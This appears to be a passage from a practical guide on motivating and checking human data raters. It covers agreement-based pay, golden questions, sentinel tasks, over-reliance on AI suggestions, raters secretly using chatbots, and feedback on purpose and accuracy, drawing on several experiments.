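Suppose a phrase is harmless to most people but a serious insult in one region, and only one rater in ten comes from that region and recognises the insult. If the project pays raters for agreeing with each other, a rater who recognises it can expect to match a random colleague 10% of the time if she flags the phrase and 90% of the time if she lets it pass. A rater who needs the money will soon let it pass, and the developer will lose the knowledge that made her worth hiring. Agreement between raters will rise, so the data will look better than before.

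Bayesian Truth Serum answers this objection in theory. If raters predict on average that 3% will flag the phrase and 10% do, flagging it earns log(0.10/0.03) = 1.2 and letting it pass loses a little. In practice, the calculation needs many raters per item, and a group of five will include two or more people from that region only 8% of the time. A rater from that region also has to understand and trust a formula with logarithms, or she may go along with the majority to be safe.

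Repeating items is a simpler way to protect raters who hold minority views, since they can disagree with everyone else and still match their own earlier answers. Golden questions are safe only if their answers are beyond dispute. A reward model trained on the majority's preferences may be very confident about an item on which a minority has good reason to differ. Before using an item as a golden question, a project could show it to people from different backgrounds and drop it if careful raters in any group often disagree with the expected answer.

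The objection is a decisive reason not to pay raters for raw agreement on matters of opinion. It does not apply to drawing a box around a pedestrian, where the one rater who sees no pedestrian is usually wrong. Even on matters of opinion, a project can use disagreement as a reason to recheck a rater's work, as long as someone reads the items before deciding that she was careless.

### Showing raters the right answers

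Raters usually don't learn which items were golden questions (items with known answers, used to check their work). Hidden scoring can distress raters, and it misses a chance to teach them. In Vroom's terms, a bonus for passing hidden checks raises instrumentality (the belief that good work will be rewarded) but does little for expectancy (the belief that effort will lead to good work).

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested the alternative, which they call visible gold. Raters drew boxes around faces in photographs, chosen from a set of 140 with 1 to 14 faces each. After submitting a golden photograph, raters in the visible-gold groups saw the correct boxes beside their own, the faces they had missed and a score. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the overlap between a rater's box and the correct box by the total area the two covered, and a missed face counted as zero. Accuracy fell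 as the number of faces rose.

| When raters saw the right answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 |
| On a fixed number of photographs at the start | 75.5 |
| On about one photograph in five throughout | 75.5 |
| Often at first, then on one in twenty | 75.7 |
| Often at first, with extra tests after a failure, a running score, bonuses and exclusion for repeated failure | 79.3 |

The simple versions raised accuracy by about 2 points, and their timing made little difference to the average. Over longer stretches of work, however, accuracy declined if people had seen answers only at the start, but stayed steady if feedback continued. Starting with frequent feedback and then reducing it used 11 golden photographs in every 100, compared with 20 at a constant rate.

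In most of the simple versions, the researchers warned raters that poor scores could lose them future work. They also tried a bonus for good scores instead of the warning, at the constant rate, and found no significant difference. A project with little money may therefore get as much from a credible warning as from a bonus, although a warning depends on raters wanting to come back.

The most elaborate version worked best, with the largest gains on photographs with many faces, and it took slightly less time per photograph than no feedback. However, it combined several changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Some of the gain probably came from losing the worst raters. The system excluded people who failed three golden photographs in a row with a low average, and many others left on their own after encountering the checks. The evidence is also weaker than the number of photographs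 suggests. Only 24 people worked without feedback, and the statistical tests treated each photograph as a separate observation, although each person's work tends to be similar in quality across photographs.

Once a rater has seen the answer to a golden question, the question can no longer test her, and she may share the answer with others. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that browser plug-ins let workers flag golden questions for each other. A project should therefore keep one set for teaching and a separate hidden set for deciding bonuses. Raters should be able to dispute the answers in the teaching set, which will also help the project find its mistakes.

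Showing raters the correct answers to test questions works well when the task is drawing boxes around faces, because nearly everyone accepts the correct box once they see it. If the task is rating condolence letters, the "right answer" would be the opinion of whoever wrote the answer key, and a rater who saw enough of these answers would learn to give that opinion instead of her own.

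## Keeping raters thinking when an AI has already given an answer

Many raters now start from an AI's answer. For example, software may have already drawn boxes around the pedestrians in a photograph, so the rater only has to confirm or correct them. This saves time if she checks the boxes carefully. But she can also approve them without looking, and her work will usually be right because the AI usually is. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer and checking would have revealed the error.

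### Why a better AI gives less reason to check

Suppose checking an AI's answer costs a rater 50 cents' worth of time and trouble, and catches 80% of the AI's errors. The project pays a bonus *B* for every item that ends up correct. If the AI is wrong on a share *p* of items, a rater who approves everything is right on 1 − p of them, and a rater who checks everything is right on 1 − 0.2p. Checking is worth her while if

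B × 0.8 × p ≥ $0.50.

The bonus has to be $6.25 when the AI is right 90% of the time and $62.50 when it is right 99% of the time.

| How often the AI is right | Share of items that checking corrects | Bonus needed per correct item | Average bonus per item for a rater who never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | $2.50 | $1.88 |
| 90% | 8% | $6.25 | $5.63 |
| 99% | 0.8% | $62.50 | $61.88 |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | $625.00 | $624.38 |

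A rater who checks everything earns only 50 cents an item more than one who checks nothing, however large the bonus. Nearly all the money goes to raters for answers the AI got right by itself. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people reviewing rises sharply as the AI improves, because they have to spend effort on output that is almost always correct.

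Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people try less when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and gave them incentives to choose the best candidates. Recruiters received recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, or received none, and they knew which group they were in. He built the résumés from an international survey that measured mathematical skills and asked recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so he could score every decision.

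Recruiters given a better AI judged candidates less accurately than recruiters given a weaker one. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* puts the weaker AI's accuracy at 75% and reports that recruiters with the better AI did not improve over time.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a model in which a recruiter can always find the right answer by making an effort. *C* is the burden of that effort as a fraction of what a right answer is worth to her. She makes the effort only if the AI's recommendation has less than a 1 − *C* chance of being right. If *C* is 0.1 and a recommendation is 89% likely to be right, she checks it and gets the answer right. If a better AI makes it 92% likely to be right, she accepts it without checking and is wrong 8% of the time. This drop in accuracy is smaller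 if checking sometimes fails to find the right answer, and in rating, checking is seldom completely reliable.

Inattention can't explain all of his results, though, because a recruiter who blindly followed a perfect AI would never make a mistake. More experienced recruiters improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their habit of thinking for themselves led them to make mistakes when the AI was perfect. A project therefore has to account for raters who overrule good suggestions as well as raters who approve bad ones.

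### Paying raters to catch planted errors

A project could keep raters alert by giving them a worse AI, but it would lose correct answers that it could have had for nothing. Planting sentinel tasks, whose suggested answers are wrong, is a better way. Suppose one item in ten is a sentinel, the rater can't tell which, and she earns a bonus *b* only for correcting one. Checking is worth her while if

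b × 0.1 × 0.8 ≥ $0.50,

so the bonus has to be $6.25. It stays at $6.25 if the AI's ordinary accuracy rises from 90% to 99% or 99.9%, because that accuracy no longer appears in the condition. The scheme is also far cheaper than an accuracy bonus. A rater who checks everything corrects a sentinel on 8% of items and earns 50 cents an item on average, while one who approves everything earns no bonus at all.

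Sentinels make raters willing to check, but the checking may still cost more than it saves. When the AI is right 99% of the time, a rater has to check 125 ordinary items to catch one real error, which costs $62.50. If an error does less than $62.50 of harm, the project should have people check fewer items.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this idea into a principal-agent model. They prove that if a project pays a fixed sum for each correct answer, average pay has to rise at least in proportion to 1/p to keep raters trying. They also show that under any payment that depends only on whether the submitted answers are correct, pay still has to rise without limit, though possibly more slowly. The second result covers ordinary golden questions. If the AI is right on 99% of them, a rater can pass nearly all by approving its suggestions.

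With sentinels, a rater in their model chooses the level of effort *e* at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here ρ is the share of items that are sentinels, μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the rater, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort burdens her. In their simplest version, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals ρ × b. More sentinels make raters try harder but, like golden questions, they add to the cost of each new label. If a project pays a flat $1 an item plus $8 for each corrected sentinel, and full effort costs a rater the equivalent of 50 cents, their formula for estimating an average puts the best share of sentinels at about 11%.

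The proofs assume that raters know the AI's error rate and the share of sentinels, that they choose whatever pays them best, and that pay can't fall below zero. A fine for each error would restore the incentive without large payments, but careful raters would sometimes be fined for honest mistakes.

The more general proof also requires one payment rule to work at every level of AI accuracy. A project that knows its AI is wrong 1% of the time could instead pay a bonus for each run of 200 items without a mistake. A rater who checks everything would earn the bonus 67% of the time, compared with 13% for a rater who approves everything. A bonus of $187 would be enough to make checking worthwhile, and would cost about 63 cents an item. However, a careful rater would miss the bonus a third of the time, and the project would need to know the right answers to all 200 items, rather than the 20 it needs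 when one item in ten is a sentinel.

Like golden questions, sentinels have to look like the rest of the work. If a rater thinks an ordinary-looking item has only a 5% chance of being a sentinel, the bonus needed doubles to $12.50. Yin and colleagues suggest making sentinels either by altering correct AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial, or by reusing real mistakes that raters corrected in the past, which look natural but may be scarce.

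In measurement tasks, a planted error also has to be the right size. A careful rater may reasonably accept a box whose edge has been moved by two pixels, while anyone can notice without looking closely that a box has been moved onto a tree. The size of the error matters less in proofreading, because most of the effort goes into finding the mistake, even when the correction is obvious.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated raters whose behaviour followed the model, using data from a survey of American voters and from research on proteins. Compared with other ways of choosing and paying for labels, sentinels cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. They still helped when the simulated raters responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected, but the simulations don't show how real people would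 respond.

The model also assumes that a rater who checks never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that checking catches 80% of errors but also leads raters to overrule 2% of correct answers. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they would correct 0.8% of all items and spoil almost 2%, so checking would make the data worse. Sentinels could add to this problem. If one item in ten is a sentinel, an AI that is right 99% of the time will seem right only 89% of the time. This may make raters more alert, like the recruiters with the weaker AI, or it may make them distrust good suggestions. A project should therefore measure how often raters overrule correct answers as well as how many sentinels they catch.

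### Sending people the items on which the AI is unsure

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025, later revised), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which items people should check and what help they should have. They had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from replies Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already settled the right answers by majority vote.

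The AI searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time on average. A majority vote among raters was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the appendix).

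The AI was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences (15%) where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for a majority of raters. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller in another project.

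They then gave each group of about 72 raters a different kind of help. The table gives average individual accuracy on those 280 sentences. The last figure is an estimate from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
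| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters the AI's full recommendation made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate, by about as much, when it was wrong. Showing the evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Neither search results alone nor a debate, in which raters saw one case for the sentence and another against it, made a significant difference. Some raters may have ignored these longer displays.

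Jain and colleagues later collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among raters with evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of these raters had done the task before, so part of the improvement over 89.3% could come from practice.

### What an accuracy bonus changed

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. New groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. One group had no help, one had evidence only and one had the full recommendation.

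The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any group. Unaided raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters shown evidence were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it, and those shown the full recommendation also did slightly worse with the bonus. When both groups had the bonus, raters shown evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unaided raters. Raters in all three groups took longer with the bonus, so it probably made them try harder.

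The bonus had one promising effect: unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the AI got wrong. This was only just statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons. Raters who saw the full recommendation still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, and the gap was, if anything, wider than without a bonus.

The bonus may have been too hard to win. Raters in the main experiments judged about 36 sentences each, and a rater with a 70% chance of getting each one right would reach 80% only about one time in nine. All the raters had also read an explanation of why fact-checking matters and a request to put quality before quantity, so some may already have been trying hard. These reasons could explain why overall accuracy didn't rise, but not why raters offered the bonus kept following bad recommendations.

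### Help that became harmful

In a third round of experiments with the same pool of raters, Jain and colleagues found that unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it had risen from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%.

Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, significantly worse than the 74.1% for raters with no help. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it was more likely to lower the accuracy of raters who could do better alone. Overall accuracy still reached 90.3% when unaided raters judged these sentences and the AI decided the rest.

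Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the improvement may have come partly from weaker raters leaving. Either way, managers can't tell from a test of AI help on new recruits whether the same help will suit the people still working six months later.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried a different bonus, which rewarded people for solving a task instead of accepting the AI's answer. In their model, a correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. A person who is right with probability P_H when working alone will accept the AI's answer if its chance of being right, P_AI, satisfies

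P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time when she works alone, earns 6 cents for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of working out the answer herself. She will accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least 63% likely to be right. If it is less than 80% likely to be right, she knows she would be more accurate working alone, but the extra pay she could expect doesn't make up for the effort.

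Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for correct answers that people work out themselves. The condition for accepting the AI's answer becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β).

A bonus of 1.25 cents exactly makes up for this rater's effort, so she accepts the AI's answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as her own. With a bonus of 3 cents, she would not accept it even if it were certain to be right. The best bonus therefore depends on how hard each item is for each rater, which a project can only estimate.

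They tested this on 180 Prolific workers, divided equally between three pay schemes. Each person had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures, choosing from 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to identify the picture themselves. Under every scheme, each person could earn at most £1.80 in rewards.

| | No bonus for solving | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
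|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved | 3p, plus 6p if solved and the AI was unsure |
| Share of AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Average number of pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, by far more than chance could explain. Holstein and colleagues also report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but overall these are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, chance alone would often produce gaps that small. The reported test statistics are roughly ten times what gaps and groups of this size would normally give. Even the gain of about 7 points on pictures where people usually beat the AI needs repeating before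 a project relies on it.

Some people also collected the bonus without thinking for themselves, by choosing to solve a picture and then entering the AI's answer, which they had already seen. The rate of choosing to solve a picture and then giving the AI's answer was 17% with no bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with a bonus on every picture. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants said they had entered the AI's answer for the money. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, which may partly explain why that group finished fewer pictures.

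### Why the results on incentives differ

Holstein's bonus rewarded people for not accepting the AI's answer, so they accepted it less often, including when it was better than their own. DeepMind's bonus instead rewarded final accuracy. A rater who thinks the AI knows more than she does can reasonably try to win that bonus by following the AI, even on sentences where she would have done better alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also had an incentive to be accurate, but those with a better AI still relied on it.

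The tasks also differed in how much people could learn from extra effort. A person who looks again at a distorted picture may see that it shows a bear rather than a dog, but a rater who rereads a fluent but mistaken argument about a sentence may only become more convinced by it. This fits DeepMind's results, in which the bonus seemed to help on the hardest sentences only if raters hadn't seen the AI's verdict. It also fits Ho's finding that bonuses work when trying harder improves the result.

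A sentinel bonus would come closer to rewarding the work a project needs, because raters earn it only by correcting an error. But persuasive mistakes would cause the same difficulty. If one item in ten is a sentinel and careful checking catches only 20% of planted errors instead of 80%, the bonus needed rises from $6.25 to $25. In that case, giving raters better evidence would probably catch errors more cheaply than raising the bonus.

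A project can test this before adopting it by planting sentinels in everyone's work and paying a randomly chosen half of the raters a bonus for correcting them. The other half would receive the same average amount as a flat supplement. The project would then compare the two groups' work on ordinary items that experts had reviewed, separating those the AI got right from those it got wrong. If the bonus group caught more sentinels but no more real errors, the raters would have learned to spot planted errors without becoming more careful.

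### Raters who secretly use a language model

Raters can also use an AI that the project didn't provide. A rater might paste the two replies about ibuprofen into a chatbot and copy its choice, and the developer would then be paying a person for another model's opinion.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and software that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cited a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people will not admit it.

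The two figures come from different platforms and methods, so they don't show whether the practice is growing. Both also come from writing tasks, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply to tasks less suited to language models. A rater who only chooses between two replies would save less typing by using a model, but she also leaves no text that software could check for signs of one.

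The usual checks on raters can reward copying from an AI. DeepMind's AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and its individual raters on 75.1%, so a rater who secretly copied a similar AI would have a much better chance of earning a bonus for 80% accuracy than one who did the work. Chatbots also do well on golden questions with clear answers, and they often give the same answer when an item is repeated. A project that promotes raters on these scores could therefore promote the ones who copy. Their answers would be least useful on items that confuse the AI, where human judgement matters most.

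Sentinel items can help detect copying from chatbots if the project builds them from mistakes that popular chatbots make. A rater who repeats several of those mistakes, on items that careful people get right, has probably copied them. The project has to renew these items often, because new models stop making old mistakes. It can also record when raters paste text or leave the page, although some will have good reasons for doing so and others will avoid detection by using a phone. The project should talk to the rater about such records before imposing any penalty, especially as close monitoring can itself weaken motivation.

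Paying raters per item rewards copying, just as it rewards skimming. Hourly pay removes most of that reward, unless raters also have to meet a quota. The project should also tell raters which tools they may use and why. A rater whose screen already shows one AI's suggestions may not realise that consulting another spoils the data. If raters need help with translation or background facts, the project can provide a tool and record which judgements they used it for.

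### Choosing what the rater sees

A project that provides AI help has three main choices. It can ask for the rater's answer before showing the AI's, show evidence without a verdict, or show the full recommendation.

Asking the rater for her own answer before showing her the AI's gives her a reason to think before the AI can influence her. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also records what she would have decided alone, so the project can count how often the AI's answer corrects her and how often it misleads her. However, she spends longer on each item, and she may click anything at first because she knows she can change it. Scoring her first answer on golden questions would discourage careless first answers.

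DeepMind's experiments best support showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict, at least for raters who are still learning. This suits tasks where facts can determine the answer, such as checking a claim about a medicine. A quotation is much less help in deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder. Raters in those experiments also spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help, including evidence alone, than with none.

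Showing raters the full recommendation is hard to justify on accuracy alone. If the rates in DeepMind's table stayed the same however often the AI was right, individual raters would do best with evidence alone when the AI was right on less than about 74% of items. Above about 76%, the project would do better to use the AI's answers without raters. The full recommendation would be best only between those two figures. Raters probably catch more errors on easier sentences than they did on these, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other work. But a project should compare its raters' accuracy with the AI's alone before assuming that having a person approve recommendations improves accuracy.

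| What the rater sees | When to use it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Her own answer first, then the AI's | The project needs independent human judgement, or wants to learn how the AI influences raters | Hasty first answers |
| Evidence without a verdict | Facts can settle the question, and tests show that raters do better with evidence than without | Longer time per item; help that practised raters no longer need |
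| Full recommendation | Someone has to approve each decision, and raters can check the AI's answer quickly | Missed sentinels; correct answers overruled |
| Nothing from the AI | Raters do as well or better alone, or the project is collecting opinions | Secret use of outside chatbots |

Whichever option the project chooses, it should keep giving raters a small random share of items without AI help. If they become as accurate on those items as on the rest, they no longer need the help.

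## Telling raters what the work is for and what came of it

Pay, checks and screen design can give a rater reason to work carefully even if she doesn't know what the work is for. A project can also tell her the purpose of the task before she starts, how accurate her judgements were, and what the raters' work changed. For example, someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in photos could learn that her boxes are used to train a delivery van's braking system, that she found 44 of the 50 pedestrians in last week's test photos, and that the system now misses fewer people who are half hidden.

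Each kind of information addresses a different doubt. Knowing the purpose of the work gives a rater a reason to care about the result, which adds to the task's value. Accuracy feedback affects expectancy because it shows her whether trying makes her right more often. News of impact affects instrumentality because it shows her that the work led to something. A rater who wants safer vans and knows she is accurate can still skim because she suspects that nobody uses her boxes.

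### Stating a purpose to paid raters

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of a stated purpose on 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. The job was to click on the centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image.

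The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. In a training video, they told the first group that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells, and thanked them. This group heard words such as "tumor" 16 times before starting work. The second group got the same instructions without any explanation of the purpose, and with the cells called "objects of interest". The third group also got no explanation, and learned that the system would not save their work, although they would still be paid.

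| | Purpose stated | No context | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labelled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

After adjusting for country, telling people the task's purpose raised the share who labelled any images by 4.6 percentage points and the share who labelled five or more by 8.5 points. Together, these effects meant that every 100 people who accepted the task labelled about 574 images if they were told its purpose and about 466 if they were given no context.

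Telling workers the purpose had much less effect on accuracy. Across all 12,724 labelled images, Chandler and Kapelner found that workers told the purpose were 0.7 points more accurate than those given no context, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows a wider gap of 2.5 points because it counts each worker equally, regardless of how many images they labelled. Accuracy was about 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, and telling workers the purpose led more of them to continue that long. The extra, less accurate work may therefore have hidden a small gain in care.

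Workers who knew that their labels would be discarded were 7.2 points less accurate than those without context, but they did not label significantly fewer images. They may have taken less care because the work was pointless, although they rated it about as meaningful as the group without context did (3.4 out of 5 compared with 3.5). They also knew that nobody would check their work, which is a sufficient reason by itself to take less care. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both could apply to a rater who suspects that her labels go unused.

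Chandler and Kapelner expected purpose to matter less to Indian workers than to Americans, because the Indian workers were more likely to depend on the platform for their main income. They found no significant difference between the countries in how purpose affected participation or the quantity of work.

A manager who adds one line to the guidelines should expect a smaller effect than this. The purpose group was thanked as well as given a reason, saw the tumour cells mentioned in eight places on the screen, and was told the work was for cancer research, which few causes match in appeal. The researchers also invented the purpose. They made the images by pasting the same 90 cells onto different backgrounds, and needed an ethics board to approve the deception. A company that invented a good cause would be lying to its workers and would lose their trust when they found out.

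The purpose group earned less per hour mostly because people chose to continue as the rate fell. Using this result to justify paying less for worthwhile work would be unfair to the raters who care most, and it would probably backfire over months, once they worked out what they were earning.

### Giving volunteers more detail

Volunteers reacted in almost the opposite way. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, ran a randomised trial on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps scientists classify images. They invited 3,300 volunteers by email to answer six questions about each of 1,061 photographs of African rangeland, such as whether it showed trees or animals. A third of the emails added that the work would advance crowd science and machine learning, and another third that it would replace hired student assistants and save the researchers time. The project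 pages repeated these messages.

| | No added message | Science and machine learning | Replacing student assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who took part | 61 | 72 | 64 |
| Photographs with all six answers right | 35% | 49% | 45% |

Both messages reduced the number of photographs each volunteer classified. Volunteers who saw no added message classified more than twice as many as those who read about student assistants. Only the message about science and machine learning produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. When Lyons and Zhang adjusted the quantities for quality, the three groups' output did not differ significantly. However, they calculated that with 260 volunteers per page, the group without a message would have outperformed the student-assistant group.

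The messages may have changed who took part, how hard people tried, or both. Volunteers who saw no added message reported spending 7 to 10 hours a month on Zooniverse, while the student-assistant group reported 3 to 6, though fewer than half of the volunteers answered the survey. With only about 65 people on each page, a few enthusiasts could also account for much of the difference in quantity.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Chandler and Kapelner compared giving workers a purpose with giving them none. The Zooniverse volunteers all knew that the photographs were for rangeland research, so the added messages could only refine a reason they already had. For paid raters, stating a purpose is better supported as a way to attract people and keep them working. Neither experiment justifies relaxing a project's checks because its cause is good.

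### Telling raters how accurate they are

A score can show a rater that someone looks at her work, but not how to improve. In *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, Hijikata (2025) tested scores with workers on CrowdWorks, a Japanese platform. The workers had to tell apart two very similar species of fleabane in 20 photographs, with written advice on the differences always on the screen. The job paid 50 yen, and workers could then choose to do another 20 for the same fee.

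After the first batch, one group saw no score, another saw the percentage they had got right, and a third saw the percentage and earned a 25-yen bonus if it was at least 80%. After excluding unreliable answers, Hijikata had 259 to 287 people in each group for the first batch. The table separates those who reached 80% on the first batch from those who didn't.

| | No score | Score only | Score and bonus |
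|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who went on to the second batch | 80% | 85% | 71% |
| Low scorers who went on to the second batch | 82% | 80% | 61% |
| High scorers' accuracy on the second batch | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Low scorers' accuracy on the second batch | 79% | 80% | 85% |

Hijikata concludes that seeing a score encouraged high scorers to continue, but the evidence is thin. The statistical test compared the score-only group with the other two combined, and the bonus group's low figure accounts for part of the difference. In groups of this size, the gap between 80% and 85% could easily be due to chance.

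Seeing their score did not make anyone noticeably more accurate. Low scorers improved a great deal in every group, including those who never saw a score, who went from 64% to 79%. Practice probably helped them, and some had been unlucky on the first 20 photographs and did better once their luck returned to normal. A manager who warns every low scorer and sees their scores rise the next week can easily credit the warning with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

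The low scorers who stayed in the bonus group reached 85% accuracy, but nearly four in ten had left, and those who expected to fail again had the most reason to leave. Individual improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. With these losses, 100 low scorers in the bonus group would produce about 1,040 correct answers in the second batch, compared with about 1,280 in the score-only group. Hijikata therefore recommends a score alone when quantity matters most, and a score with a bonus when quality does.

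It is unclear why a bonus would drive people away. Low scorers had just learned that they had missed it. Hijikata suggests that high scorers may have felt satisfied after winning it, and that the sum was too small to be worth more work. High scorers also had to collect the bonus through a separate task that required a password.

Hettiachchi's raters saw the correct boxes beside their own and became slightly more accurate, although some of them also faced warnings or bonuses. Feedback on particular mistakes is more likely to help than a percentage, because a rater who sees only "75%" knows that she is confusing the flowers but not which feature misled her.

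### Reviewers who doubted that their work mattered

People who review an AI's output can doubt their usefulness even when they know exactly what the work is for. In co-design workshops that Faas and colleagues ran in 2025, 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing marks, which they soon found impossible and frustrating. Some felt useless, lazy or bored. One concentrated on answers with full marks, because errors seemed easiest to find there, and felt bad about taking points from students.

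Another participant in the same group had a better time by looking for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. The exercise had the same purpose for both participants, but this one had turned it into a goal that one person could reach in 20 minutes and that would clearly matter to somebody. Several groups then designed screens to make such goals easier to find. One wanted to start with the answers on which the AI was least confident, where people were most needed. Faas and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers see the effect of their work by showing at once how a change to the grading scheme alters the spread of marks.

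In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then tried several of these ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant to discuss exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

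At the first workshop, tutors described the reviewing as boring and tedious. They had enough freedom and the workload was manageable, but they didn't know whether their comments did any good. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and other features | They valued the control, and found the work less monotonous |
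| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for the others | It gave them a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | They liked it but wanted comments more often |
| Revised AI instructions | Made the assistant act on common themes in the tutors' comments | The purpose became clearer, but the revision happened only once |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They said little about it; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
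| Student messages | Let tutors write to the student concerned | It was a more direct way to correct a problem, but students were anonymous and could not reply |

The filter and peer sharing helped most. Tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels, so the sharing page met a need that the original screen had not. Their ratings did not entirely match what they said, since all but one rated the reviewing as no more sociable than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that a little contact made the tutors notice how much more they lacked.

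After all six changes, tutors still doubted that their comments had an impact, for reasons that a better screen could not fix. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so they led to only one revision of the assistant's instructions, which mainly told it to keep explanations of context short and give away less in its hints. Even a tutor who noticed the difference couldn't tell whether her own comments had contributed, or whether students had learned more as a result.

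Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, either. Tutors disagreed about how much help it should give, and one realised he had objected to something in one conversation and asked for it in another, so acting on one tutor's comments could undo another's. A sharing page lets tutors discover and argue about these disagreements, but the lecturer or someone else with authority has to settle them before the promise that "your comments will improve the assistant" has a definite meaning.

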